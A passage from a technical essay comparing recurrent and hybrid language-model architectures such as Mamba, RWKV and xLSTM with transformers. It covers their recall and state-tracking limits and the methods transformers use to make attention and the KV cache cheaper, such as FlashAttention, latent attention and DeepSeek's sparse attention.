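The sixfold saving in data may not come from the architecture, because Google and Meta used different training data. De and colleagues' comparison with their own transformers is more informative. At equal compute, the hybrid model, Griffin, had a slightly lower loss than the transformer. Hawk, which is purely recurrent, had a slightly higher loss, although the gap seemed to narrow as compute increased.

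Waleffe and colleagues note that Griffin's accuracy also fell on texts longer than its attention window, even when those texts were shorter than its training passages. Google released Griffin models with 2 and 9 billion parameters as RecurrentGemma, but its main open line, Gemma, took a different approach. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) describes Gemma 4 as mixing full and windowed attention, with no recurrent layers.

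### xLSTM

The first xLSTM models from Hochreiter's group had at most 1.3 billion parameters. They had lower perplexity than Llama-style transformers, Mamba and RWKV-4 trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and the researchers argued that xLSTM would be a serious competitor if the trend held. In 2025 the group scaled the design to 7 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens. They reported that xLSTM 7B ran faster than other models of its size, but they claimed only comparable quality.

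Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, then made the most ambitious case for a pure recurrent model. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The largest runs used 8.5 × 10^22 operations. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every amount of compute they tested.

This is much better evidence than a comparison of a few models from different laboratories. Both designs were trained on the same data, and the relation between compute and the best transformer size matched earlier research, which suggests that the transformers were reasonably sound. But both designs used a training recipe derived from xLSTM 7B's, and Hochreiter and several colleagues work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. It would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison with a recipe tuned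 for transformers.

The xLSTM's advantage also seems to come from needing less computation, not from learning better per parameter. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM and the best transformer reached about the same loss when they had the same number of parameters. The xLSTM's layers needed fewer operations at the main passage length of 8,192 tokens, so the same amount of computation could train a larger model.

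A rough calculation shows why this advantage might shrink as models grow. In a standard transformer layer of width d, the work that doesn't depend on the length of the text is about 24d² operations per token. In a passage of n tokens, comparing tokens adds an average of about 2dn operations per token. This increases the layer's work by a fraction of about n/(12d), which falls as d grows if n stays the same.

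| Width of the model | Added cost of attention at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 33% |
| 4,096, typical for 7 billion parameters | 17% |
| 16,384 | 4% |

A recurrent layer needs some extra computation, so the real saving is smaller. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* that a 1-billion-parameter transformer needs about 18% more operations than a Mamba of the same size on 8,000-token passages. At a fixed passage length, the saving is largest for the small models that researchers can afford to test. The saving would grow again if developers did most of their training on much longer passages.

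Beck and colleagues measured training quality by loss on web text, so their scaling results don't show whether a large xLSTM can do the phonebook task. Mamba-2 fell behind on this kind of task at 8 billion parameters, despite good scores elsewhere.

### Why the early evidence looked so strong

Average loss can hide a serious weakness in copying. Suppose one token in a hundred must be copied exactly from earlier text, and a recurrent model's loss on those tokens is 1 higher than a transformer's. This raises its average loss by only 0.01. If it predicts the other 99 tokens slightly better than the transformer does, it can have lower perplexity and still be unable to repeat a phone number reliably. Common benchmarks don't reveal much more, because many of their questions are only a sentence or a paragraph long.

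Early models were also trained on short passages, 1,024 tokens for RWKV-4 and 2,048 for Mamba. Tests at these lengths understated recurrent models' difficulty with recall, because short passages put little strain on a fixed-size memory. They also understated the models' main advantage, efficiency, since Gu and Dao found that Mamba's core computation became faster than the best implementation of attention only beyond about 2,000 tokens.

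Some early tests used very long inputs, but the tasks were artificially simple. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall which symbol had followed another, and it then did this perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens. The vocabulary had only 16 symbols, and the model had to remember only one relevant association. This is weak evidence that it could look up a number in a phonebook, which contains hundreds of associations, any of which might be needed.

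The choice of transformer baseline could easily affect a comparison more than the difference in architecture does, as Mamba's results against Pythia and Transformer++ suggest. A research group that has spent months improving its own design also has little reason to put as much effort into the transformer it compares against. Using the same settings for both doesn't fully solve this, since settings that suit one architecture may be poor for another.

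Small scale made all of these problems worse. A researcher with a limited budget can measure loss precisely at 1 billion parameters, but models of that size still score near chance on tests of many abilities that distinguish useful models. Nvidia's pure models scored near chance on MMLU even with 8 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens. The more important comparisons were possible only once a company could afford to train several large models that it had no plans to sell.

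### Did the rivals lack compute and software?

Developers of recurrent models can reasonably reply that transformers had far more money and engineering behind them. RWKV's 14-billion-parameter model took about 2.8 × 10^22 operations to train, by Peng and colleagues' method of counting. The largest Llama 2 model, from the same year, took about 30 times as many.

The software was also immature. Waleffe and colleagues left the original Mamba out of their longer runs because it trained almost three times slower than Mamba-2. In early versions of vLLM, a program for running language models, users of models with Mamba layers had to guess how much memory to reserve, and a wrong guess could crash the program. PyTorch reports that rewriting this software raised the speed of one small IBM hybrid by as much as 91% with no change to the model, so earlier timings would have badly understated its potential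 speed.

According to its model card, *RWKV7 7.2B 20260805*, a checkpoint from August 2026, still has fast code only for some hardware and settings. The card also rules out some forms of speculative decoding unless the user saves earlier copies of the state. In speculative decoding, a method that uses less compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them, so the model must sometimes discard a draft and go back to its earlier state.

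A lack of resources is a good explanation for why there have been so few large tests, but it doesn't explain their results. Nvidia had enough compute, and its hybrid trained at 29.9% of the processors' theoretical speed, close to the transformer's 30.7%. Better software would not have fixed Mamba-2's failures in copying tasks such as recalling a phone number. Google and Microsoft also had enough compute, and both moved towards designs with attention.

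### The largest pure recurrent models

The largest pure recurrent models trained from scratch have about 14 billion parameters. Batista and colleagues list RWKV's 14-billion-parameter model, from 2023, as the largest of the published recurrent and long-convolution designs they surveyed. The largest models have therefore barely grown since then. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a study of Mamba's problems with retrieval, still relied on two pure models from 2024, Nvidia's Mamba-2 and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter Codestral Mamba.

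Developers have made larger models by converting transformers. Batista and colleagues cite LoLCATs, a method that replaced the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with a linear form. Conversion takes little computation because the new model inherits most of what the transformer learned, but this also makes it weak evidence that a recurrent model could have learned the same things itself. *ARWKV R1 7B* reports that after Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was converted to RWKV-7, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 82% to 40%. A later reasoning version recovered only to 56%. The training was very short, so a more thorough conversion might do better.

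RWKV-7 with 13.3 billion parameters is probably the strongest large model trained as a recurrent network. It averages 6.843 on Uncheatable Eval, compared with 6.845 for Qwen3-14B, a transformer that Alibaba released in April 2025. The two models' scores differ much more on some types of text.

| Text, lower is better | RWKV-7, 13.3 billion | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 9.85 | 10.57 |
| News | 8.20 | 8.45 |
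| Computer science papers | 7.11 | 7.00 |
| Python code | 3.89 | 3.31 |
| C++ code | 4.03 | 3.44 |

RWKV scores about 17% worse on code, which matters because programming is one of the main commercial uses of language models. Weak recall may contribute, since code often repeats exact names, but a different mix of training data could produce the same gap.

The model also scores 76.5% on MMLU. That is far above any score in Nvidia's 2024 experiment, but it is weak evidence about architecture because, according to RWKV's model card, pre-training included instructions, conversations and reasoning examples. The developers list some of the datasets but don't detail how they used them, according to the European Open Source AI Index. RWKV's evaluation page has retrieval scores only for the older RWKV-6. The 7-billion-parameter version of RWKV-6 scored between 1% and 48% on three tasks that required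 finding one entry among many, while Llama 2 scored between 60% and 100%.

RWKV-7 therefore ranks close to a good mid-sized transformer from early 2025 at predicting text, but behind it on code. It is far behind the leading models of late 2026. Kimi K3, a hybrid, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as RWKV-7, although it uses only some of them for each token.

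## What does a fixed-size memory fail at, and what does it do better?

A model with a fixed-size memory can't recall arbitrary details from a long enough text, but some recurrent designs track a changing situation better than transformers do. Researchers have proved versions of both claims, and small experiments mostly agree. But the proofs concern texts of unlimited length, and real models often fail on much shorter texts than the proofs require.

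### Copying from memory

Suppose a model's state has 10 bits, so it can take only 1,024 values. The model reads three random letters and must then write them out from the state alone. There are 17,576 possible strings, so many of them must leave the model in the same state, and from the same state it always writes the same answer. It can therefore copy at most 1,024 of the strings and fails on at least 94% of them, regardless of its training. With four letters, it fails on about 99.8%.

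*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved a limit on how accurately any recurrent model with a fixed-size state can copy its input. If the state has |S| possible values and the model must copy L random tokens from a vocabulary of D, its error rate is at least 1 − |S|/D^L. Adding parameters doesn't lower this bound unless it also enlarges the state.

Real states are much larger than 10 bits. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the 2.57 MiB state of one Mamba-2 layer in Nvidia's Nemotron model could hold about 1.4 million tokens. Yet the pure Mamba models in Nvidia's 2024 experiment began to make mistakes on the phonebook task at about 500 tokens. The counting argument can't explain most failures in practice, so recurrent models apparently don't learn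 to use all their memory.

To copy text, a transformer can take the last few tokens it has written, find the same sequence in the original, and write the token that comes next there. This goes wrong only if the sequence occurs more than once in the original. In 1,000 random letters, the chance that any sequence of eight letters repeats is below 1,000²/26⁸, or about 1 in 200,000. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this and that its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length, although the KV cache still grows in proportion to the text.

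They then trained transformers and Mambas of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples. In another experiment, they trained the models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately past 50 tokens, while the transformers' declined gradually. A transformer with a position encoding designed for this task was almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. It also seemed to use the procedure in the proof, since its accuracy began to fall when the researchers inserted repeated sequences of five or more letters.

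The same difference appeared in models trained on ordinary text. With a phonebook of at least 70 entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of the same size, so they were not simply worse language models.

Another experiment by Jelassi and colleagues suggests that the problem is storage rather than lookup itself. They gave models a short sequence and asked for the tokens that followed it in a longer string. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the short sequence came after the string. When the short sequence came first, Mamba generalised perfectly and beat some of the transformers, because it could ignore everything that didn't match.

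### Recall in ordinary text

Ordinary text also requires recall, even though few people ask a language model to copy random letters. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later says "Tim" again, the model should predict "Rice". Researchers call this associative recall. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much it matters by training 17 models of five designs, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same data.

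They singled out each token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text but rare in the training data, because a model could have memorised a common pair such as "of the". These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the alternatives. The table shows perplexity for models of about 360 million parameters, including H3, an early design that combines a state-space layer with gates.

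| Design | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

On recall tokens, attention had a perplexity of about two, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options, while RWKV's was almost four. RWKV was slightly better on all other tokens. Increasing model size did little to help with recall, and an attention model with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

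Earlier researchers had missed the problem because their artificial recall tests were too easy. A typical test had one question, at a fixed position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues designed a harder version with several questions at varying positions and a large vocabulary. They proved that models built from gates and fixed convolutions must be wider to pass this test on longer texts, while attention models don't need to be.

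They also found that adding a little attention, only at repeated pairs of tokens, closed 97.4% of the gap. This somewhat overstates how well the remedy works, since the researchers used the same kind of repeated pairs to define recall, but prototypes that learned where to apply attention brought similar improvements. The 82% figure applies only to designs that predate Mamba. Newer rivals, which choose what to store based on the text, may lose less.

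### What one attention layer restores

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that adding a single attention layer at the end of a recurrent model is enough, in principle, for it to catch up with transformers on tasks such as finding the token at a given position or the token that followed a given word. If the model can also write out its reasoning, it can carry out any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which covers most practical computation.

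A problem can require recall without appearing to. Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a network of points and lines is a tree, meaning that exactly one route connects any two points. Suppose a text lists many points, each attached to one of two hubs, and ends by adding a line between two neighbouring points in the list. The new line completes a tree if the two points belong to different hubs, but creates a loop if they share one. Any neighbouring pair could be the one joined, so the model has to remember the hub of every point.

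Wen and colleagues trained small models on networks of 16, 32 and 64 points. Even with written-out reasoning, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the networks grew, while a Mamba with one added attention layer performed about as well as a transformer.

The researchers found a similar pattern with real questions. They compared a transformer of 1.3 billion parameters with a Mamba and a hybrid of similar size that other researchers had trained to imitate it. All three could answer the 350 chosen questions when given only the two relevant paragraphs. As the researchers mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs, Mamba's accuracy fell most, while the hybrid did much better with only four attention layers. Accuracy stayed stable for all three when the relevant paragraphs came last, so the length of the text didn't cause the drop.

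### Following a changing situation

State tracking, by contrast, needs little memory. Suppose five balls lie in a row and a text lists a long series of swaps, such as 1 and 3, then 3 and 5. To say where a ball ends up, a reader needs to remember only the current arrangement. There are 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough for a text of any length. But the reader has to apply the swaps in order.

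A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all tokens in parallel. Earlier work had shown that this restricts what a transformer can compute before it writes its first token of output. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as complexity theorists widely believe, no fixed number of layers can solve the ball problem at every length. A deep transformer could still, in principle, handle quite long lists, because a parallel scan combines 1,024 swaps in only ten rounds.

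Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the state-space models S4 and Mamba have the same limit as transformers, even though they update a state token by token. Mamba's update only multiplies each stored number by a factor and adds something new. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, as halving a number and then taking a tenth gives the same result as taking a tenth and then halving. But the order of swaps does matter, as swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB.

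Merrill and colleagues also trained models on a version of the ball problem with 60 possible arrangements. A simple recurrent network solved it with one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the series grew, though the two state-space models often needed fewer than the transformer. All three also needed more layers for longer series on an easier problem that the theory doesn't rule out, so part of the difficulty may be in learning the solution.

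Tracking variables through a computer program has the same structure, as does tracking a chess game from moves that give only the starting and finishing squares. But Merrill and colleagues note that standard chess notation may make the task easier, and that one existing test of tracking objects in stories is not hard in this sense.

### How the delta rule can swap

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, showed that DeltaNet can escape the limit if β can rise to 2 instead of 1. The delta rule multiplies the content under the current key by 1 − β, so this factor can then fall as low as −1. This very small change adds no computation.

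The earlier example shows why this helps. Anna is in room 30 and Ben is in room 7, so the state is (30, 7). Suppose they trade rooms, and the layer uses the key (0.71, −0.71), which picks out the difference between the two room numbers, with a new value of 0. If β is 1, the layer erases the difference and leaves (18.5, 18.5), so both room numbers are lost. If β is 2, it reverses the difference and leaves (7, 30), the correct swap.

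The researchers tested this on parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 256. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The wider range raised DeltaNet's score from 0.017 to 1.000 and Mamba's from 0.000 to 1.000, while a transformer scored 0.022. On swaps of five objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, but Mamba still did poorly, as expected from the argument about order.

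One delta-rule step can perform only one swap. When each token could rearrange all five objects at once, every model failed before length 30. Taking several steps per token would solve this in theory, but each extra step adds computation.

The wider range helped little with ordinary language in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. General performance stayed about the same, and DeltaNet's predictions of code and mathematics improved slightly. This is some evidence that hard state tracking is rare in ordinary text, or that models of this size make little use of it.

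*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample to Grazzi and colleagues' proof that a model without negative factors can't solve parity. The counterexample exploits the way computers round numbers. The paper also divides state tracking into four levels, which correspond to setting a variable once, changing it to a new value, changing it by reference to itself (as in x = x + 5), and swapping variables.

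Among models trained directly on these state-tracking tasks, those with recurrent layers could, at the first three levels, handle inputs much longer than any they had trained on. At the fourth level they could do this to a limited extent. Transformers failed to do it even at the first level. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels, but did worse on the others as inputs got longer, and scored nearly zero on the hardest problems.

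### Can written-out reasoning or tools remove the limits?

Written-out reasoning largely removes the transformer's theoretical limit. The model can write down the arrangement after each swap and read it back, so each new token adds another step of sequential computation. Earlier proofs, which Wen and colleagues summarise, show that transformers can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm this way. But writing out the order of five balls after each of 10,000 swaps takes at least 50,000 tokens, while a suitable recurrent layer can keep track as it reads. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that combining recurrent and attention layers can shorten the reasoning that some problems require.

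The same remedy doesn't work for recall. Wen and colleagues proved that if a recurrent model's memory grows more slowly than the text, no amount of written-out reasoning lets it reliably recall an arbitrary item from a long enough text. When a question comes after the text, everything the model writes is based on the question and its memory of the text, so it can't recover information that the memory has lost. Reasoning does help recurrent models with other problems.

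Tools can restore recall by letting a model go back to the original text. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model that can search its input for patterns gains the same theoretical power as one with an added attention layer. A tool that only returns the token after a given word isn't flexible enough, because it can't find the token at a given position when, for example, every second word is the same. When they wrote, there was also no training data for this kind of search.

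A service could instead feed the text to the model again after the question, so that the model can pick out what is relevant. This would work well for a single fact, but it would take a lot of compute for a programming task that needs hundreds of lookups, each depending on the last.

### Why these results point to hybrids

A pure recurrent model needs either a memory that grows with the text or a way to return to the text, and attention provides both. A few attention layers restore most of the lost recall, while the remaining layers stay more efficient. Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids for this reason in early 2024, and Nvidia's hybrid later passed the phonebook test with only four attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill and colleagues, 2026) also argues that hybrids can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

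Efficiency on long texts is a more dependable reason to add recurrent layers to a transformer than better answers. Transformers can already track a state by writing it down, and many recurrent layers, including Mamba-2's, don't add the ability to track items through arbitrary swaps.

Replacing too many attention layers could also do harm. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of lookups in which each answer determines where to look next. For a chain of L steps, L + 1 full-attention layers are enough. A hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers fails on long enough inputs, even if it has an enormous number of linear-attention layers. The result looks alarming because MiniMax had already reported weaknesses in multi-step reasoning in its own hybrid.

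But the proof applies only to inputs far longer than any used in practice. For a two-step chain and a layer with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the input length would have to be a number with almost 5,000 digits. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to decide how many attention layers to keep, and can settle that only through experiments with trained models.

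## How did transformers cut the cost of attention?

Transformer developers made attention more efficient by moving less data, storing less for each token and, most recently, attending to only a small selection of earlier tokens. Rival architectures therefore had to compete with transformers that kept improving. The 80-layer transformer in the first section needs 328 gigabytes of cache for a million tokens, while a transformer that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026 needs less than one gigabyte. Some quadratic work remains, but it now takes much less computation.

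### When quadratic cost matters

*How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook written largely at Google DeepMind, compares attention with the rest of a transformer's work in its chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. In a typical modern layer of width D, multiplying by the parameters takes about 32D² operations per token. (The figure of 24D² used earlier is for a simpler feed-forward layer.) Comparing a token with T others and averaging their values takes about 4TD. The ratio of attention to everything else is therefore

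4TD / 32D² = T / (8D)

This ratio holds for the last token of a text. Averaged over the whole text, it is half as large, because earlier tokens attend to fewer tokens. For a large model with a width of 8,192, attention's share of all operations is as follows.

| Length of text | Share for the last token | Average share over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 6% | 3% |
| 128,000 tokens | 66% | 49% |
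| 1,000,000 tokens | 94% | 88% |

Until recently, developers did most pre-training on passages of a few thousand tokens, so a rival architecture that needed no operations for attention would have saved about 3% of the operations in a large model. The textbook concludes that the quadratic growth in attention's operations isn't a huge obstacle to training large models on longer texts either. In a smaller model with a width of 4,608, attention takes as many operations as the rest of the model when the text is about 37,000 tokens long.

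When a model generates text, the bottleneck is rereading the cache. In the original design, the processor does only about one operation for each byte it reads, although an H100 could do about 295 in the time that read takes. Shrinking the cache therefore helps more than reducing the arithmetic.

### FlashAttention

A simple implementation of attention writes its table of scores to the graphics processor's main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, and then reads the resulting weights to average the values. For one head and 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes, while the queries, keys and values together take up only about 6 megabytes.

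Tri Dao, who later co-invented Mamba, and his colleagues removed most of this traffic in *FlashAttention* (2022). Their software processes the keys and values in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fast memory, and never writes out the full table. The softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a sum over all tokens, which isn't known until the last block. The software therefore keeps a running maximum, sum and output, and rescales the sum and output whenever the maximum rises.

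Suppose the first block has scores of 1 and 2. The software subtracts the maximum, 2, from each score and adds the exponentials, exp(−1) + exp(0), to get 1.368. If the next block has a single score of 4, the maximum becomes 4. The software then multiplies the old sum by exp(2 − 4), which gives 0.185, and adds exp(0) for the new score, for a total of 1.185. Computing all three scores together gives the same total.

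FlashAttention gives the same answer as ordinary attention, apart from rounding. Its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, although the number of operations still grows with the square of that length. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, puts the speed-up at two to three times over standard code. This weakened the case for approximate methods. Dao and colleagues pointed out that many of them reduced arithmetic without necessarily saving time, because their designers had ignored memory traffic.

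Later versions adapted the method to newer chips. FlashAttention-3 ran up to twice as fast as its predecessor on the H100, according to the software company Modular. *FlashAttention-4* reports up to 1.3 times the speed of Nvidia's library on the newer B200, using 71% of the chip's theoretical capacity. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports another 7.3% gain on average. Compared with code running at 71% of capacity, code that used the full capacity would be only 1.4 times faster, so larger savings now have to come from doing less computation.

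### Storing less for each token

The 328-gigabyte figure in the first section already reflects one large saving. A model with a width of 8,192 would typically have 64 heads of 128 numbers each. In the original transformer, every head stores its own key and value, so 80 layers would need 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or 2.6 megabytes, per token. A million tokens would take about 2,620 gigabytes.

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, proposed multi-query attention in 2019. Each head keeps its own queries, but all heads share one key and one value, which cuts the cache in the example to 41 gigabytes. This is a severe restriction because every head has to search the same keys. In 2023, Joshua Ainslie and colleagues introduced grouped-query attention as a compromise, in which each group of heads shares a key and a value. With eight groups, the cache takes 328 gigabytes.

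DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, from 2024, stores one compressed list of numbers per token, called a latent. Each head has its own matrix W for turning the latent c into a key, and another for turning it into a value. The software doesn't have to rebuild the keys, because

q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c

The model can transform the query once and compare the result directly with every stored latent. The same method works for the values. If the latent has 512 numbers, the example's cache falls to 82 gigabytes, a quarter of the grouped version's size, and the heads can still attend to different things.

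Latent attention does more arithmetic than grouped-query attention, but it suits graphics processors because it does more operations for each byte read from memory. With grouped queries, eight heads share each stored key and value, so the processor does about 8 operations per byte. In latent attention, all 64 heads use the same stored latent as both key and value, which raises the figure to about 128. Mamba, one of the transformer's leading rivals, does about 2.5 when generating text. Attention can therefore use a graphics processor far better than Mamba, at least in this part of the computation.

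### Sliding windows and fewer bits

A layer with a sliding window attends only to the most recent tokens, perhaps the last 128, and discards older keys and values, so its memory has a fixed size, like a recurrent layer's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) recommends that software for running the model treat the window's contents as the state of a state-space model.

If 60 of the example's 80 layers used windows of 128 tokens, those layers would need about 8 megabytes of cache in total, and the other 20 would need about 20 gigabytes. Replacing the same 60 layers with recurrent ones would save about as much memory. A developer who only wants a smaller cache can therefore use windowed layers, which are familiar and run on existing software.

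Windows can also make answers worse. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, MiniMax compared full attention in every layer with a mixture of full and windowed layers. Both versions scored 99 on two retrieval tasks with 32,000 tokens. On a task of finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the mixture scored 72. Results on ordinary benchmarks were mixed, and the mixture did better on two tests of agents.

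Developers can also quantize the cache, which means storing each number with fewer bits. DeepSeek-V4 keeps most of its cache in 8 bits instead of 16. DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses 4 bits for the main cache. Every 16 numbers also share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so DeepSeek trained the model with the rounding in place, and it reports only a marginal loss of performance. It left the windows at 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding.

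The table applies each saving on top of the previous ones.

| Design of the 80-layer example | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 64 heads | 2,621 kB | 2,621 GB |
| Grouped queries, eight groups | 328 kB | 328 GB |
| Latents of 512 numbers | 82 kB | 82 GB |
| Windows in three quarters of the layers | 20 kB | 20 GB |
| 4.5 bits per number | 5.8 kB | 5.8 GB |

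The total reduction is about 455-fold. The savings multiply because they separately reduce how much each layer stores, how many layers store the whole text, and how many bits each number takes. Any losses in quality could also accumulate, and this calculation doesn't measure them.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons between tokens, which a smaller cache does not, but it has to find the right earlier tokens without doing the full comparison first.

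DeepSeek's solution, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), is a small extra component called an indexer. It gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

The sum runs over a small number of indexer heads. Each head j has a short query q and a weight w, both computed from the current token, and all heads share one short key k for each earlier token. Suppose there are two heads, with weights of 0.5 and 2. If an earlier token's key gives products of 3 and −1 with the two queries, the negative product counts as zero, and the token's score is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5. A token with products of 1 and 2 scores 4.5 and ranks higher.

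The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. For the millionth token, this reduces the main attention's work by a factor of about 490. Unlike a recurrent layer, it keeps the tokens it skips in the cache, where the indexer can select them for a later token.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first froze everything else and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict where full attention put its weight. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The experimental model performed about as well as the original on standard benchmarks and in a public vote between chatbots, and scored four points higher on an independent test of long documents. This is fairly good evidence that the selection did little harm, though the extra training could have hidden a small loss.

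The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its total work grows with the square of the text's length. It needs little compute because it has few heads and can use low-precision numbers. Subquadratic, a company that says its own sparse attention avoids this scoring step, objects to the quadratic growth in DeepSeek's method, according to the business technology site Verdict.

In the worked example, selection reduces the amount of cache that the 20 full layers read to generate the millionth token from 5.8 gigabytes to about 12 megabytes. But if the indexer keeps a key of 128 four-bit numbers per token in each of those layers, it has to read about 1.4 gigabytes of keys. Total reading then falls only by a factor of about four, and the indexer does almost all of the reading that remains. Its keys also increase the size of the cache by nearly a quarter.

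### How DeepSeek's latest models reduce the rest

DeepSeek-V4 therefore shortens the text before searching it. Roughly half of its layers merge every 4 tokens into one cache entry, then use an indexer to select from these entries. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both kinds of layer also have a window over the last 128 tokens, which keeps the most recent text available in full detail.

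At a context length of a million tokens, the larger version of V4 needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and a cache 10% as large. DeepSeek estimates that this cache is about 2% the size of the one a comparable model with grouped-query attention would need.

V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing caches between layers. Only four of its 40 layers store entries for the whole text. Three store one entry for every two tokens and one stores an entry for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, 288 for the main attention and 68 for the indexer, so the cache takes 890 bytes per token, which matches the figure DeepSeek reports. A million tokens take 0.89 gigabytes. DeepSeek's first model needed about 389 kilobytes per token, 437 times as much.

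The model also computes its upper 20 layers' long-range caches from the output of the lower 20. It can therefore skip the upper layers for most of a prompt, which nearly halves the computation needed to process it. DeepSeek took the idea from YOCO, a later design by the developers of RetNet, one of the transformer's rivals.

DeepSeek reports that lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises V4.1-Flash's operations per generated token by only a quarter, counting low-precision operations as less than full operations. A rough calculation suggests that the indexers cause most of this increase. Four layers scan the whole text, and four later ones search only about 16,000 candidates that an earlier layer has picked. At a million tokens, this takes about 2.6 million scores of 8,192 operations each, or 21 billion operations, compared with about 32 billion for the model's 16 billion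 active parameters.

DeepSeek counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a normal one, so the indexers' computation counts as about 5 billion normal operations. At ten million tokens it would count as about 51 billion, more than the rest of the model's computation. The quadratic computation remains, but for this design it becomes dominant only at lengths well beyond those the model supports.

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches the quality of the base version of the larger V4 with a third of the parameters, but attributes this partly to better training data. The comparison therefore can't show how the compressed attention affected quality.

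### Did cheaper attention remove the reason to switch?

The rivals' strongest commercial argument was that a fixed-size memory makes long texts cheap to process. Transformers have weakened it considerably by raising the text length at which recurrent layers start to save memory. In Nvidia's Nemotron model, a recurrent layer uses less memory than an attention layer after about 660 tokens, or a page or two of text. Forty such recurrent layers would hold about 108 megabytes, and V4.1-Flash's long-text cache doesn't reach that size until about 121,000 tokens, the length of a long book. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and developers could compress recurrent states too.

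Sparse attention is also easier to adopt. DeepSeek converted a finished model with under a trillion tokens of further training, and Verdict reports that the savings let it roughly halve its prices. A company considering a pure recurrent model would have to accept weaker recall to reduce computing costs that sparse attention had already lowered. Verdict expects developers to add sparse methods to the transformer rather than replace it. Chinese developers are already doing this, including MiniMax with its M3 model.

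The counterargument is that reasoning models and agents have made texts much longer. DeepSeek says it compressed V4.1-Flash's cache mainly because of agents. It keeps caches on disk for at least 72 hours so that users can resume their work, which makes storage and data transfer expensive even when each cache is small. Ten thousand saved sessions of a million tokens each would take about 9 terabytes at 890 bytes per token, and about 3,300 terabytes at the 328 kilobytes per token in the grouped-query example.

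This reply is right about demand, but it doesn't show that recurrent models will meet it. DeepSeek faced the same demand and responded with more compression and sparser attention. Longer texts make a recurrent model's savings more valuable, but they also make its main weakness, recall, more important, since an agent may need an exact file name from several hours earlier.

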